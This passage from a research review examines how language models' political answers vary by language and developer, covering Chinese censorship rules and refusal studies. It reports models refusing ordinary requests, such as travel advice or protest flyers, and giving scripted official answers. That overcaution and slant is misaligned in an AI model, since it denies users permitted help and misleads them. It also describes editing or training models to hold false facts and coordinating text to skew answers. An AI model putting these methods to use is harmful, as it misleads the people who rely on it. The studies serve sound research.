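The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. The lean was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3.

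Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared the results with three outside measures:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favorable view of Russia | 35 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.43 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.71 | −0.74 to −0.64 |

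In countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers, people tended to like Russia more and governments tended to do less for Ukraine. The pattern held in all three models and barely changed when any one pair of statements was removed. But the intervals are too narrow, because they treat the countries as fixed and account only for chance in the choice of topics and in the models' ratings. For public opinion, the standard formula for a correlation across 35 independent countries would give an interval of about 0.29 to 0.76.

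Chupilkin suggests that information warfare could explain the pattern, but did not trace any narrative through training data. The results don't fit a simple version of that explanation. The Russian government tightly controls its press, yet the Russian answers were only about three points more Russia-leaning than the average country's, and the Mandarin answers were more Russia-leaning than the Russian ones. The Russian answers may not lean further because many people outside Russia, including exiles and Ukrainians, write in Russian.

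Ordinary public opinion could also explain the closest matches. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland have the most pro-Ukrainian balances after Ukraine, and the press is fairly free in the first three. Their newspapers and citizens probably support Ukraine without anyone ordering them to. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models absorb the views common in a language than it is that states put those views there.

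### Four rival explanations

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because press freedom varies together with many other things. These are the main alternatives and the best available control for each:

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Free media are negative | Newspapers in free countries criticize their own governments more | Check whether the gap exists in unfree countries, not only in free ones |
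| English text is slanted | English pages are harsher about unfree governments | Use Chinese or Spanish as the comparison language |
| Models are weak in some languages | Vaguer answers contain less criticism | Ask about other countries in the same languages |
| Popular opinion differs | Citizens of unfree countries praise their governments more | None across the 37 countries; in China, compare scripted news with other Chinese text |

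### Negative news in free countries

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the first rival explanation. The team had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with the World Press Freedom Index. Every model underrated most countries, from 71% of them for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. On average, the models underrated a country by 2.5 more points for each additional 10 points it scored on the index. The team suspects this is because journalists in free countries can report on threats to the press, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports.

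That may be right, but a model that rarely gives high scores would produce the same pattern. It would underrate the freest countries the most, regardless of its training data about them.

Waight and colleagues also point to negative news to explain why some models were less favorable to free countries in those countries' own languages. Negative news would make the trend across countries steeper without any state involvement. But it can't explain why answers about the least free countries are more favorable in their own languages than in English, unless the English answers are unusually unfavorable.

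### The slant of English text

English could well be a skewed baseline. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant ideological differences between languages within each model. As models grew, answers in most languages moved toward the libertarian left, while those in Turkish and Slovenian stayed closer to the center. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even the differences among English, Spanish and French were large enough to affect comparisons between models. So a gap with English isn't enough to show state interference. The stronger evidence is that gaps grow as press freedom falls.

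English-language newspapers could produce that trend too if they wrote more harshly about Turkmenistan than about Denmark. To check, the team repeated the study with a random 30% of the prompts, replacing English first with Spanish and then with Chinese. They chose Spanish as a relatively neutral language. Chinese was a harder test because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which should shrink the gap in unfree countries.

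The pattern remained in all four models with Spanish and in all but Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. This is fairly good evidence that English slant doesn't fully explain the pattern. However, models may rely on English text even when answering in Spanish, so the Spanish result is less independent of English than it appears.

### Weak performance in small languages

If a model knows a language badly, the judge may see little difference between its answers. That would pull a country's score toward 50%, which would hide an effect of media control in Turkmen or Tajik but wouldn't create one. Poor knowledge of the language could create a gap if it made answers vague, because a vague answer may leave out criticism and seem kinder than a detailed English one.

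The amount of text in each language is unlikely to explain the trend on its own. A model that is vague in Turkmen for lack of text should be vague about every government, so its Turkmen answers should seem kinder to the United States as well. Answers to the prompts about the United States and China generally didn't show this pattern, although those in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China. Estonian and Icelandic also have few speakers, but are spoken in countries with free presses. Vietnamese has almost as much text in CulturaX as Japanese, although Vietnam has little press freedom.

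Weak performance is a bigger problem for Chupilkin's comparison. A model that didn't understand the statements might rate both sides alike, giving a balance of zero. Since every real balance is negative, a zero would look like a lean toward Russia. If a model rated both sides alike on 43% of the topics and gave the average country's balance of −48 on the rest, its score would be about −27, the same as Sango's.

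The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning country score, −38, which Chupilkin notes alongside its military ties with Moscow. Its official languages are French and Sango, so if the score averages the two, the French balance must be about −49. That is slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country, so the country's Russia-leaning position would come entirely from Sango. Sango has little online text, as do the official languages of Maldives and Laos, which are also near the Russia-leaning end. The translations were only checked automatically, which makes these scores even less certain.

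Poor understanding of a language doesn't always pull a model's scores toward neutral, though. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) measured political stance with 62 statements per language. The average score was 1.2 in both Amharic and Northern Sotho, compared with −1.1 in English. A small language can therefore produce a definite slant that has nothing to do with the local government. Factual questions about the war, with agreed answers, would show how well the models understood each language.

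This problem probably has less effect on the correlation with aid, the strongest of the three, because that correlation covers only countries that the aid tracker follows as donors. Most of those are rich countries whose languages have plenty of text.

### Popular opinion

The controls do least to rule out the possibility that people in countries with less press freedom simply write more favorably about their governments. Prompts about the United States can't rule this out, because these people would favor only their own governments. Changing the comparison language doesn't help either, since the favorable writing would still be in the Turkish or Vietnamese text.

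Some evidence counts against ordinary patriotism as the explanation. Patriotism should also make Danish answers kinder to Denmark than English ones, and they don't seem to be. It could therefore explain the differences only if it were stronger, or at least more visible online, where the press is less free. The Llama 2 experiment also suggests that scripted news affects a model's answers more than ordinary patriotic writing does, but it covered only one language, and the cross-country study didn't include any measure of public opinion.

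Adjusting for reported approval of the government would help only partly. If two countries had equally popular governments but different levels of press freedom, a larger gap in the less free one would suggest that media control plays a role. But state media also influence what people think, and people in unfree countries may be afraid to answer pollsters honestly. The adjustment could therefore remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

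Press freedom also tends to go together with democracy and wealth, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably. The cross-country result is therefore a correlation, although it is strong and held when the models were changed. The causal evidence comes from the Chinese experiment, and applying it to Turkey or Vietnam assumes that state-shaped text affects models in much the same way there.

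Researchers could test that assumption by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with Vietnamese state news and a matched set of independent Vietnamese writing. They could also train copies of one open model on text in a single language from before and after a sudden change in press freedom. Popular opinion and the model's skill in the language would probably change more slowly than the newspapers, so a quick shift in the answers would be much better evidence that media control was the cause.

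## Telling inherited slant from refusals that developers build in

Any developer can pick up censored and state-written text from the web, but a government's orders to developers bind only the companies it can punish. If orders are the main cause of slanted or missing answers, models from different countries should differ a great deal even when they answer in the same language. Most research on this concerns China, which has published rules and several leading developers.

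### China's rules for AI services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. The rules took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model a laboratory builds only for its own research.

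The final version requires a security assessment only from services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), whereas an earlier draft would have made every provider apply for one before launch. A chatbot for the general public almost certainly still qualifies. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

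CEIAS also describes the approval test, for which the provider submits 2,000 questions. For at least 90% of them, the model must either refuse or give an answer the state permits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also checks compliance after launch. Pan and Xu cite its report on a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. In it, the regulator credits the developer BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the company 360 with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

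The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires developers to sample each source of training data, reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and then filter what they keep. At least 90% of the model's raw output, before any other software processes it, must be free of 31 listed risks. A developer therefore can't comply just by putting a filter in front of an unrestricted model. The standard's translators doubt that its strictest parts are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

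The standard also says that a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content. Together with the 5% limit on wrong refusals, this gives companies a reason to train models to give the official answer instead of refusing. The rules also cover training data, so besides building in refusals and official answers, a Chinese developer may remove pages from the data that censors had left online.

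### Varying the developer and the language separately

To separate inherited slant from developers' restrictions, researchers need at least four measurements, taken by asking a Chinese model and a foreign one the same questions in both Chinese and English. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Developer | Questions in Chinese | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
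| Chinese | 40% | 35% |
| Foreign | 5% | 2% |

If *r* is the refusal rate, *C* and *F* stand for the Chinese and foreign developers, and *zh* and *en* for the languages, the average effects are

$$\text{language}=\frac{(r_{C,zh}-r_{C,en})+(r_{F,zh}-r_{F,en})}{2},\qquad \text{origin}=\frac{(r_{C,zh}-r_{F,zh})+(r_{C,en}-r_{F,en})}{2}$$

Here the effect of language is 4 percentage points and the effect of origin is 34 points, which suggests that the developers built in most of the refusals. If the refusals came only from Chinese-language text that both developers had used, both models would refuse often in Chinese and seldom in English. A test that used only paired prompts wouldn't compare models of different origin, so it would miss the slant in a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which favors China in both languages.

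Chinese companies probably train on more Chinese text than foreign ones do, so the origin effect includes some inherited slant. A foreign company's safety training may work differently in Chinese, so the language effect can include refusals that the company built in. Questions on less sensitive subjects help with both problems, because a model that is generally cautious or weak in Chinese should do badly on those too.

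### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu used this design with four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They asked each model each of 145 questions 100 times. Nearly every question was "Please tell me about" followed by a subject, such as Charter 08 or mass detentions in Xinjiang. Some of the subjects came from human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

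The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Lengths are in characters and leave out refusals. A range means that Pan and Xu ran the model at several temperatures, which control how random its answers are.

| Model | Developer's country | Refusals | Length, all questions | Length, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 386–425 | 579–602 |
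| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 244–251 | 321–325 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2 | United States | at most 2.8% | 318 | 322 |
| Llama 2 (uncensored) | United States | 2.8% | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% | 513–518 | 541–550 |
| GPT-4 | United States | at most 2.8% | 382–390 | 413–416 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0% | 965–998 | 1,102–1,125 |

The models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The English results cover only three of the Chinese models, because Pan and Xu questioned Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

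The 30 less sensitive questions concern subjects on which China publicizes an official account or allows discussion, including Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused these far less often, so a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain most of their refusals. In Pan and Xu's breakdown by topic, BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and hardly ever refused questions about leaders and policies.

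Pan and Xu also report that Chinese models gave shorter answers even after they excluded refusals. This is true on average, but much of the difference is due to GPT-4o's very long answers. GPT-4 wrote less than ChatGLM, and both versions of Llama 2 wrote less than DeepSeek. Comparing each model's own answers across question sets is more convincing. BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek wrote 25% to 50% more on the less sensitive questions than on the full set, while the increase for American models was at most about 14%. The less sensitive subjects include some very famous people, about whom any model can write at length, but that applies to the American models too.

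The results on accuracy are mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate of such answers was 6% to 10% for the American models, about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and about 22% for DeepSeek. BaiChuan's rate is similar to the American models' partly because it refused so often. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

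ChatGLM was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused least. This is consistent with an effect of regulation, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that it also came from an academic group. They say their study is observational and can't establish that the rules caused the refusals. I still think the case for built-in restrictions is strong, because the refusals vary with both the developer's country and the sensitivity of the subject. It is hard to think of a technical weakness that would stop a model from describing Charter 08 but not the Charity Law.

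The restrictions can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

### Why refusals and favorability give different answers

Pan and Xu measured refusals and found that a model's origin matters more than language. Waight and colleagues measured favorability and found large differences between languages within a single model. These results are compatible because a model can answer a question in both languages and still favor China more in one of them. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, so it did not refuse more often in Chinese than in English. Yet in Waight and colleagues' audit, its Chinese answers usually favored China more than its English answers did.

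Language can also make a large difference for Chinese models when the measure is something other than refusals. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four of them 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and treated Taiwan separately. An LLM judge recorded how often answers drifted from the country in the question to China and its official positions. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The table shows how often material about China replaced much of the answer on the ten most affected topics.

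| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

These models might have picked up official phrasing from Chinese web pages, or their developers might have trained them to give official answers, using mostly Chinese examples. CEIAS tested no foreign models, which would have been the most helpful comparison. Qwen's result is some evidence that web pages aren't the whole explanation, since Alibaba presumably trained it on much of the same Chinese text as its competitors used. CEIAS also asked each question only once and used a service that passes requests to several hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions.

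### Measuring omissions

Noels and colleagues looked for refusals and soft censorship in 14 models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, and they wrote the descriptions in the six official languages of the United Nations.

To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had another model read each description and note whether it praised or accused the person in connection with international crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models that described the person made the same point, they counted any model that didn't make it as practicing soft censorship. For example, a description of Joseph Stalin that left out accusations of genocide could count.

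Under the 80% rule, if all 14 models describe a person, at least 12 must mention a fact before the method counts its absence from the others as an omission. Three of the 14 are Chinese. If all three left out a fact that the other 11 mentioned, only 79% would have mentioned it, and the method would not record the omission. The method is therefore better at detecting one company's habits than restrictions that a government imposes on all its companies.

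The results for omissions are correspondingly weak. The models reached the required level of agreement about crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. The models with the most omissions, including Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, also gave shorter answers, which leave out more information of every kind. Still, Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out points that other models made about them.

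The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others, but both refused most often in Arabic, so their refusals depended more on whom the question was about than on whether it was in Chinese. Both Russian models also gave identical stock replies to different questions, which suggests that a separate filter produced them.

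### Restrictions in the weights and in the service

Only restrictions in the model itself count toward the imprint, so researchers need to distinguish them from those imposed by a separate filter. They can do this by testing an open-weight model without the filter. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, restricts its answers even when run on users' own computers, so these restrictions must be in the weights.

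Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly but that three American models did not treat as harmful. On these questions, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering and gave either a refusal or a standard statement of China's position. The team then translated the questions into three other languages and had GPT-4.1 classify R1's responses.

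| Language | Restricted responses | Explicit refusals, as a share of restricted responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The English figure is 100% because the team kept only questions that R1 restricted in English. The rates in other languages could only be the same or lower, so the table doesn't show that R1 is stricter in English. The drop in Korean and Farsi may mean that DeepSeek did less of this training in those languages, as Naseh and colleagues suggest.

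Explicit refusals were very rare. R1 refused about 270 of the questions in English and about two in Chinese, and nearly all its other restricted responses were official statements. Counting only refusals would make R1 look freer in Chinese than in English, and hardly restricted in either.

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, restricted only 13.4% of the same questions. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained version, so the two share most of their training text, and the difference probably comes from post-training. The comparison exaggerates that difference because the team selected the questions for R1's failures, not V3's. It is still some of the best evidence that a developer's later training can restrict a model far more than the web pages it learned from do.

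Chinese companies also add filters to their chatbots. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five services in March 2025, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times. They compared the data each service sent with what appeared on the screen to find out when it blocked an answer. All five services could block a question when it arrived, or block an answer while writing it or afterwards. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi could also block after searching the web. The table shows the share of questions each service blocked at least once.

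| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Block rates depended far more on the company than on the language. Three of the services blocked more questions in Traditional characters than in Simplified ones, the opposite of what one would expect if censored mainland text were the cause. Ablove and colleagues did not count refusals that came from the model itself, so Doubao may have refused more questions than its low block rate suggests.

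Blocks on incoming questions were very consistent, with four of the services blocking the same questions on all five attempts. Blocks on answers were less consistent, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions trigger the filter. In one case, Qwen plainly named Xi Jinping as China's leader, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. A tester who saw only the warning would have recorded a refusal by the model. Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, where filters can also operate, so their refusal rates may include blocks by filters as well as refusals by the models.

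### Developers outside China

Western companies' chatbots also refuse more often in some languages than in others. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) found that Google's Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian. Google is American, so its home government can't have ordered these refusals to protect Putin. The refusals a company builds in are therefore not always required by a state. Google may have been cautious about Russian politics in general, or its filters may have worked differently in Russian.

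The developer's region also affects how favorable the answers are. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages in late 2024. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. To compare the ratings, the team labeled the figures with 61 political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union.

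Ratings varied with both the language and the developer's region. When answering in Chinese, models were more positive about figures who support China and very negative about those who oppose it. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. But this comparison changes both the developer and the language, so it can't show how much each contributes.

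Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the slant, and they acknowledge that training data and developers' choices are closely linked. YandexGPT, for example, has a Russian developer and, because it supports only Russian and English, a large share of Russian text in its training data.

Buyl and colleagues compared models from two Chinese companies that are subject to the same rules, with both models answering in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favorable to figures who support the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan leaned toward those who support China and Russia. They suggest that Alibaba is competing for users abroad and Baidu for users at home. If so, commercial strategy accounts for some of the differences between countries' models that might otherwise be attributed to regulation.

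### Refusing to criticize governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the government in the prompt instead. In March 2026 the board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of them actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The board sent all the prompts in English from Australia.

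On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive states and 14% of those about the freer ones. Individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, restrictive states | Refusals, freer states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
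| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The difference depended on the task. When the Oversight Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of states. Taiwan was an exception among the freer places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, but only 7.5% of requests to criticize those of the other four freer places.

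DeepSeek's models had gaps of 26 and 28 percentage points, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. So models can protect restrictive governments more than others even when their developers aren't subject to Chinese rules. Companies that sell to the same customers can also differ completely, as can two models from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash, unlike Gemini 3 Pro, refused nothing.

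The board says it can't determine the cause. It saw only the models' responses, and the same refusals could come from biased training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. The board also tested only in English, so it can't show whether the gap grows in Thai or Turkish, as one might expect if local text were responsible. The models' explanations are little help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping, its stated reason was that it couldn't criticize "any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump.

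Some of the refusals may have come from accurate information. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request for a flyer about the king of Thailand, citing the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. A model can learn about these real laws from independent newspapers and human rights reports. If its developer has trained it to avoid putting people in danger, it may refuse to help a Thai protester even if no state ordered the refusal or slanted its training text. That wouldn't count as an imprint, because the counterfactual model would have learned about the same laws and refused too.

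## Whether models reconcile conflicting accounts

Even a model with no political restrictions has to produce some answer when its training text contradicts itself. To reconcile the conflicting sources, it would have to give the same account in every language, either weighing the sources or reporting that they disagree. Models seldom do this even when researchers give them two contradictory documents, and pretraining does little to teach them to do it with contradictions they have memorized.

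### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a factory fire kills some workers. In language A, 900 documents put the death toll at 12, while 100 documents in language B put it at 40. No document mentions both tolls, and nobody writes about the fire in language C. A model trained on all 1,000 documents could keep a separate account for each language, favor one account in every language, blend the two, or report the disagreement and its sources.

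| Outcome | Answer in A | Answer in B | Answer in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | 12 | 40 | Unpredictable |
| Dominance | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Blend | 12 in 90% of runs, 40 in 10% | The same mixture | The same mixture |
| Reported disagreement | Both tolls, with their sources | Both tolls, with their sources | Both tolls, with their sources |

The blend in the table assumes that the model copies the frequencies in its training text. Averaging the tolls by frequency would give 14.8 (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40). A model is less likely to produce that figure because no document contains it. In a longer answer, a blend might combine the toll from one account with the cause of the fire from the other.

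A single answer of 12 in language A fits every outcome except a reported disagreement. Asking in language B as well helps to show whether the model gives a separate account in each language or one account dominates in both. To detect a blend, researchers have to ask the same question many times, with the software set to let the answers vary. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that gives 12 a probability of 90% will answer 12 every time. The same model can therefore look dominated by one account at that setting and blended at another.

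If 12 dominates, researchers could train a new model with the numbers of documents swapped. If frequency decided the first result, the new model should answer 40 in every language. If it still answers 12, language A probably has some other advantage.

To test whether a model will report that accounts disagree, researchers have to ask an open question, because a reply limited to a number can't show the disagreement. They also have to keep pages that compare the tolls out of the training text. On the real web, an encyclopedia article may list both figures, and a model could repeat them without comparing the accounts itself. That answer would be just as useful to the reader, but it wouldn't show that the model can reconcile accounts that nobody has compared.

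### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model ignores language and gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 40 a probability of 0.1, its average penalty on the death toll is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$$

Suppose every document in language A gives a figure as 12 and every document in language B gives it as 40. A model that assigns a probability of 1 to 12 in language A and to 40 in language B receives no penalty for the figure. The preceding words always show which language a document is in, so pretraining rewards keeping separate accounts. It doesn't reward reporting the disagreement, because none of these documents do so.

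*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) argues that a model with conflicting facts may give several answers at random or settle on the most frequent one.

A model can keep separate accounts only if it learns both of them well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency also affects recall within individual languages. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times. A toll that appears in only 100 documents might be hard to recall even in language B, and the model could then answer 12 instead.

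### Shared weights and knowledge barriers

An account can spread from one language to another because they share weights in the model. In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese scripts also changed the answers in Japanese, which shares many tokens with Chinese. Waight and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe English as an internal pivot language, meaning that a model does some of its processing in a form close to English even when the question and answer are in another language. If so, an English account could spread further than its share of the documents suggests. In the example, the model might answer 40 in every language if language B were English.

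Too close a connection to English also causes problems. When asked questions in languages that share English's script, the model that von Rad and colleagues studied often gave the right answer, but in English. They think some other languages were too weakly connected to English for the model to retrieve the answer. Training the model for consistency reduced both problems.

A knowledge barrier exists when a model has learned a fact in one language but can't use it in another. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) points out that translating a quiz into several languages is a poor test of this, because the model may have learned the answers separately in each language. It proposes multiple-choice questions that mix languages, so that the model has to connect them. Barriers help to keep conflicting accounts separate, because a model that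 can't retrieve language B's toll while answering in language A can't detect that the two accounts conflict.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, ran the experiment closest to the death-toll example. They directly edited the weights of four models to make them state about 1,000 false facts. They made the edits in Chinese, in English or in both. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B reproduced the false facts after edits with a method called MEMIT.

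| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% score in Chinese after English edits is probably about what an unedited model would get, because the score compares individual tokens and a model can get partial credit by chance. Another editing method scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English regardless of the language of the edits, which suggests that it changed almost nothing. Compared with those scores, hardly any of the MEMIT edits made in one language carried over to the other.

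Hu and colleagues also found that the weight changes for Chinese and English were almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.042. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated changes to millions of weights are usually almost at right angles to each other. The cosine between two batches of edits in the same language would be a useful comparison.

The separation may also depend on the editing method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method in one language can carry over to others. Qi and colleagues' false claim about Steve Jobs also spread from English to Spanish. *CLM-Bench* gives both languages the same false answer, so its scores don't measure what happens when the answers in the two languages conflict.

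### Training on contradictory facts

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on one account in one language and a contradictory account in another. The available experiments use contradictory accounts in a single language. They can show what leads a model to favor one account, but not whether it would retain both if they were in different languages.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

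$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was at most 49% in models of that size or smaller, and about 50% in models with up to 3 billion weights. The models therefore modestly favored correct solutions over random errors but not over consistent ones, except for one simple false rule against which the correct solution's share was 56%.

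Frequency had a much larger effect. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false one in 90%.

A scripted death toll is the same on every page that repeats it, while independent estimates usually vary. Suppose that 400 pages repeat an official toll of 12, and 600 independent pages are evenly divided among 36, 38, 40 and 42. A model that copies these frequencies gives 12 a probability of 40% and each of the other tolls 15%. By coordinating its text, a state can therefore make its own figure the model's most likely answer even when most pages contradict it.

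A text's style also affects which account a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had five texts giving one set of facts in one style and five giving a different set in another. The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of tests, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Chinese models trained on Chinese biographies also favored newspaper style over social media style. State media use newspaper style, while witnesses often write informally.

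Li, Cao and colleagues then put invented newspaper names at the start of the biographies. For some people, they added extra texts that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model learned to prefer that group's claims even about people who had no extra texts. In another test, they made most of the other texts agree with the novels, and the preference for newspaper style reversed. The model was evidently learning which sources most of the other texts supported. A model could learn to prefer state outlets for the same reason where most of the text comes from a state.

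*Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies training models to believe false facts, reports that agreement among the training documents and direct statements of the false fact mattered more than how credible the documents looked. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

No one seems to have directly tested whether the order in which a model sees contradictory facts affects which one it favors. There is some indirect evidence in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), in which a model learned one fact and then ten more. Afterward, it could answer questions about the first fact about 46% of the time if the later facts came as varied examples, but only about 8% of the time if they came as repeated statements. Repetitive text late in training may therefore make earlier facts unusable, but the experiment did not measure which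 of two contradictory facts a model favors.

A model may retain an account in its weights even when it outputs a conflicting one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on biographies, half of which described people for whom there were two conflicting versions. They compared these models with copies trained on only one version. In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew more confident through the middle layers (layers are the successive steps of a model's processing). The copy trained on conflicting facts became less certain only in the last eight layers.

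Pham and colleagues could also change which version a small Llama model gave by replacing the output of one late layer with the output from the copy trained on a single version. This switched the answer in 62% of conflicts about invented people and 43% of conflicts about real subjects. They suggest that the model may store the competing facts separately. If it does, a model that gives the official toll in every language could still have the other toll in its weights, and a test of only its usual answers would miss it.

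### Conflicts among retrieved documents

A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve both accounts, so knowledge barriers matter less. *Faux Polyglot* found that models preferred documents in the language of the question, but the documents were fictional.

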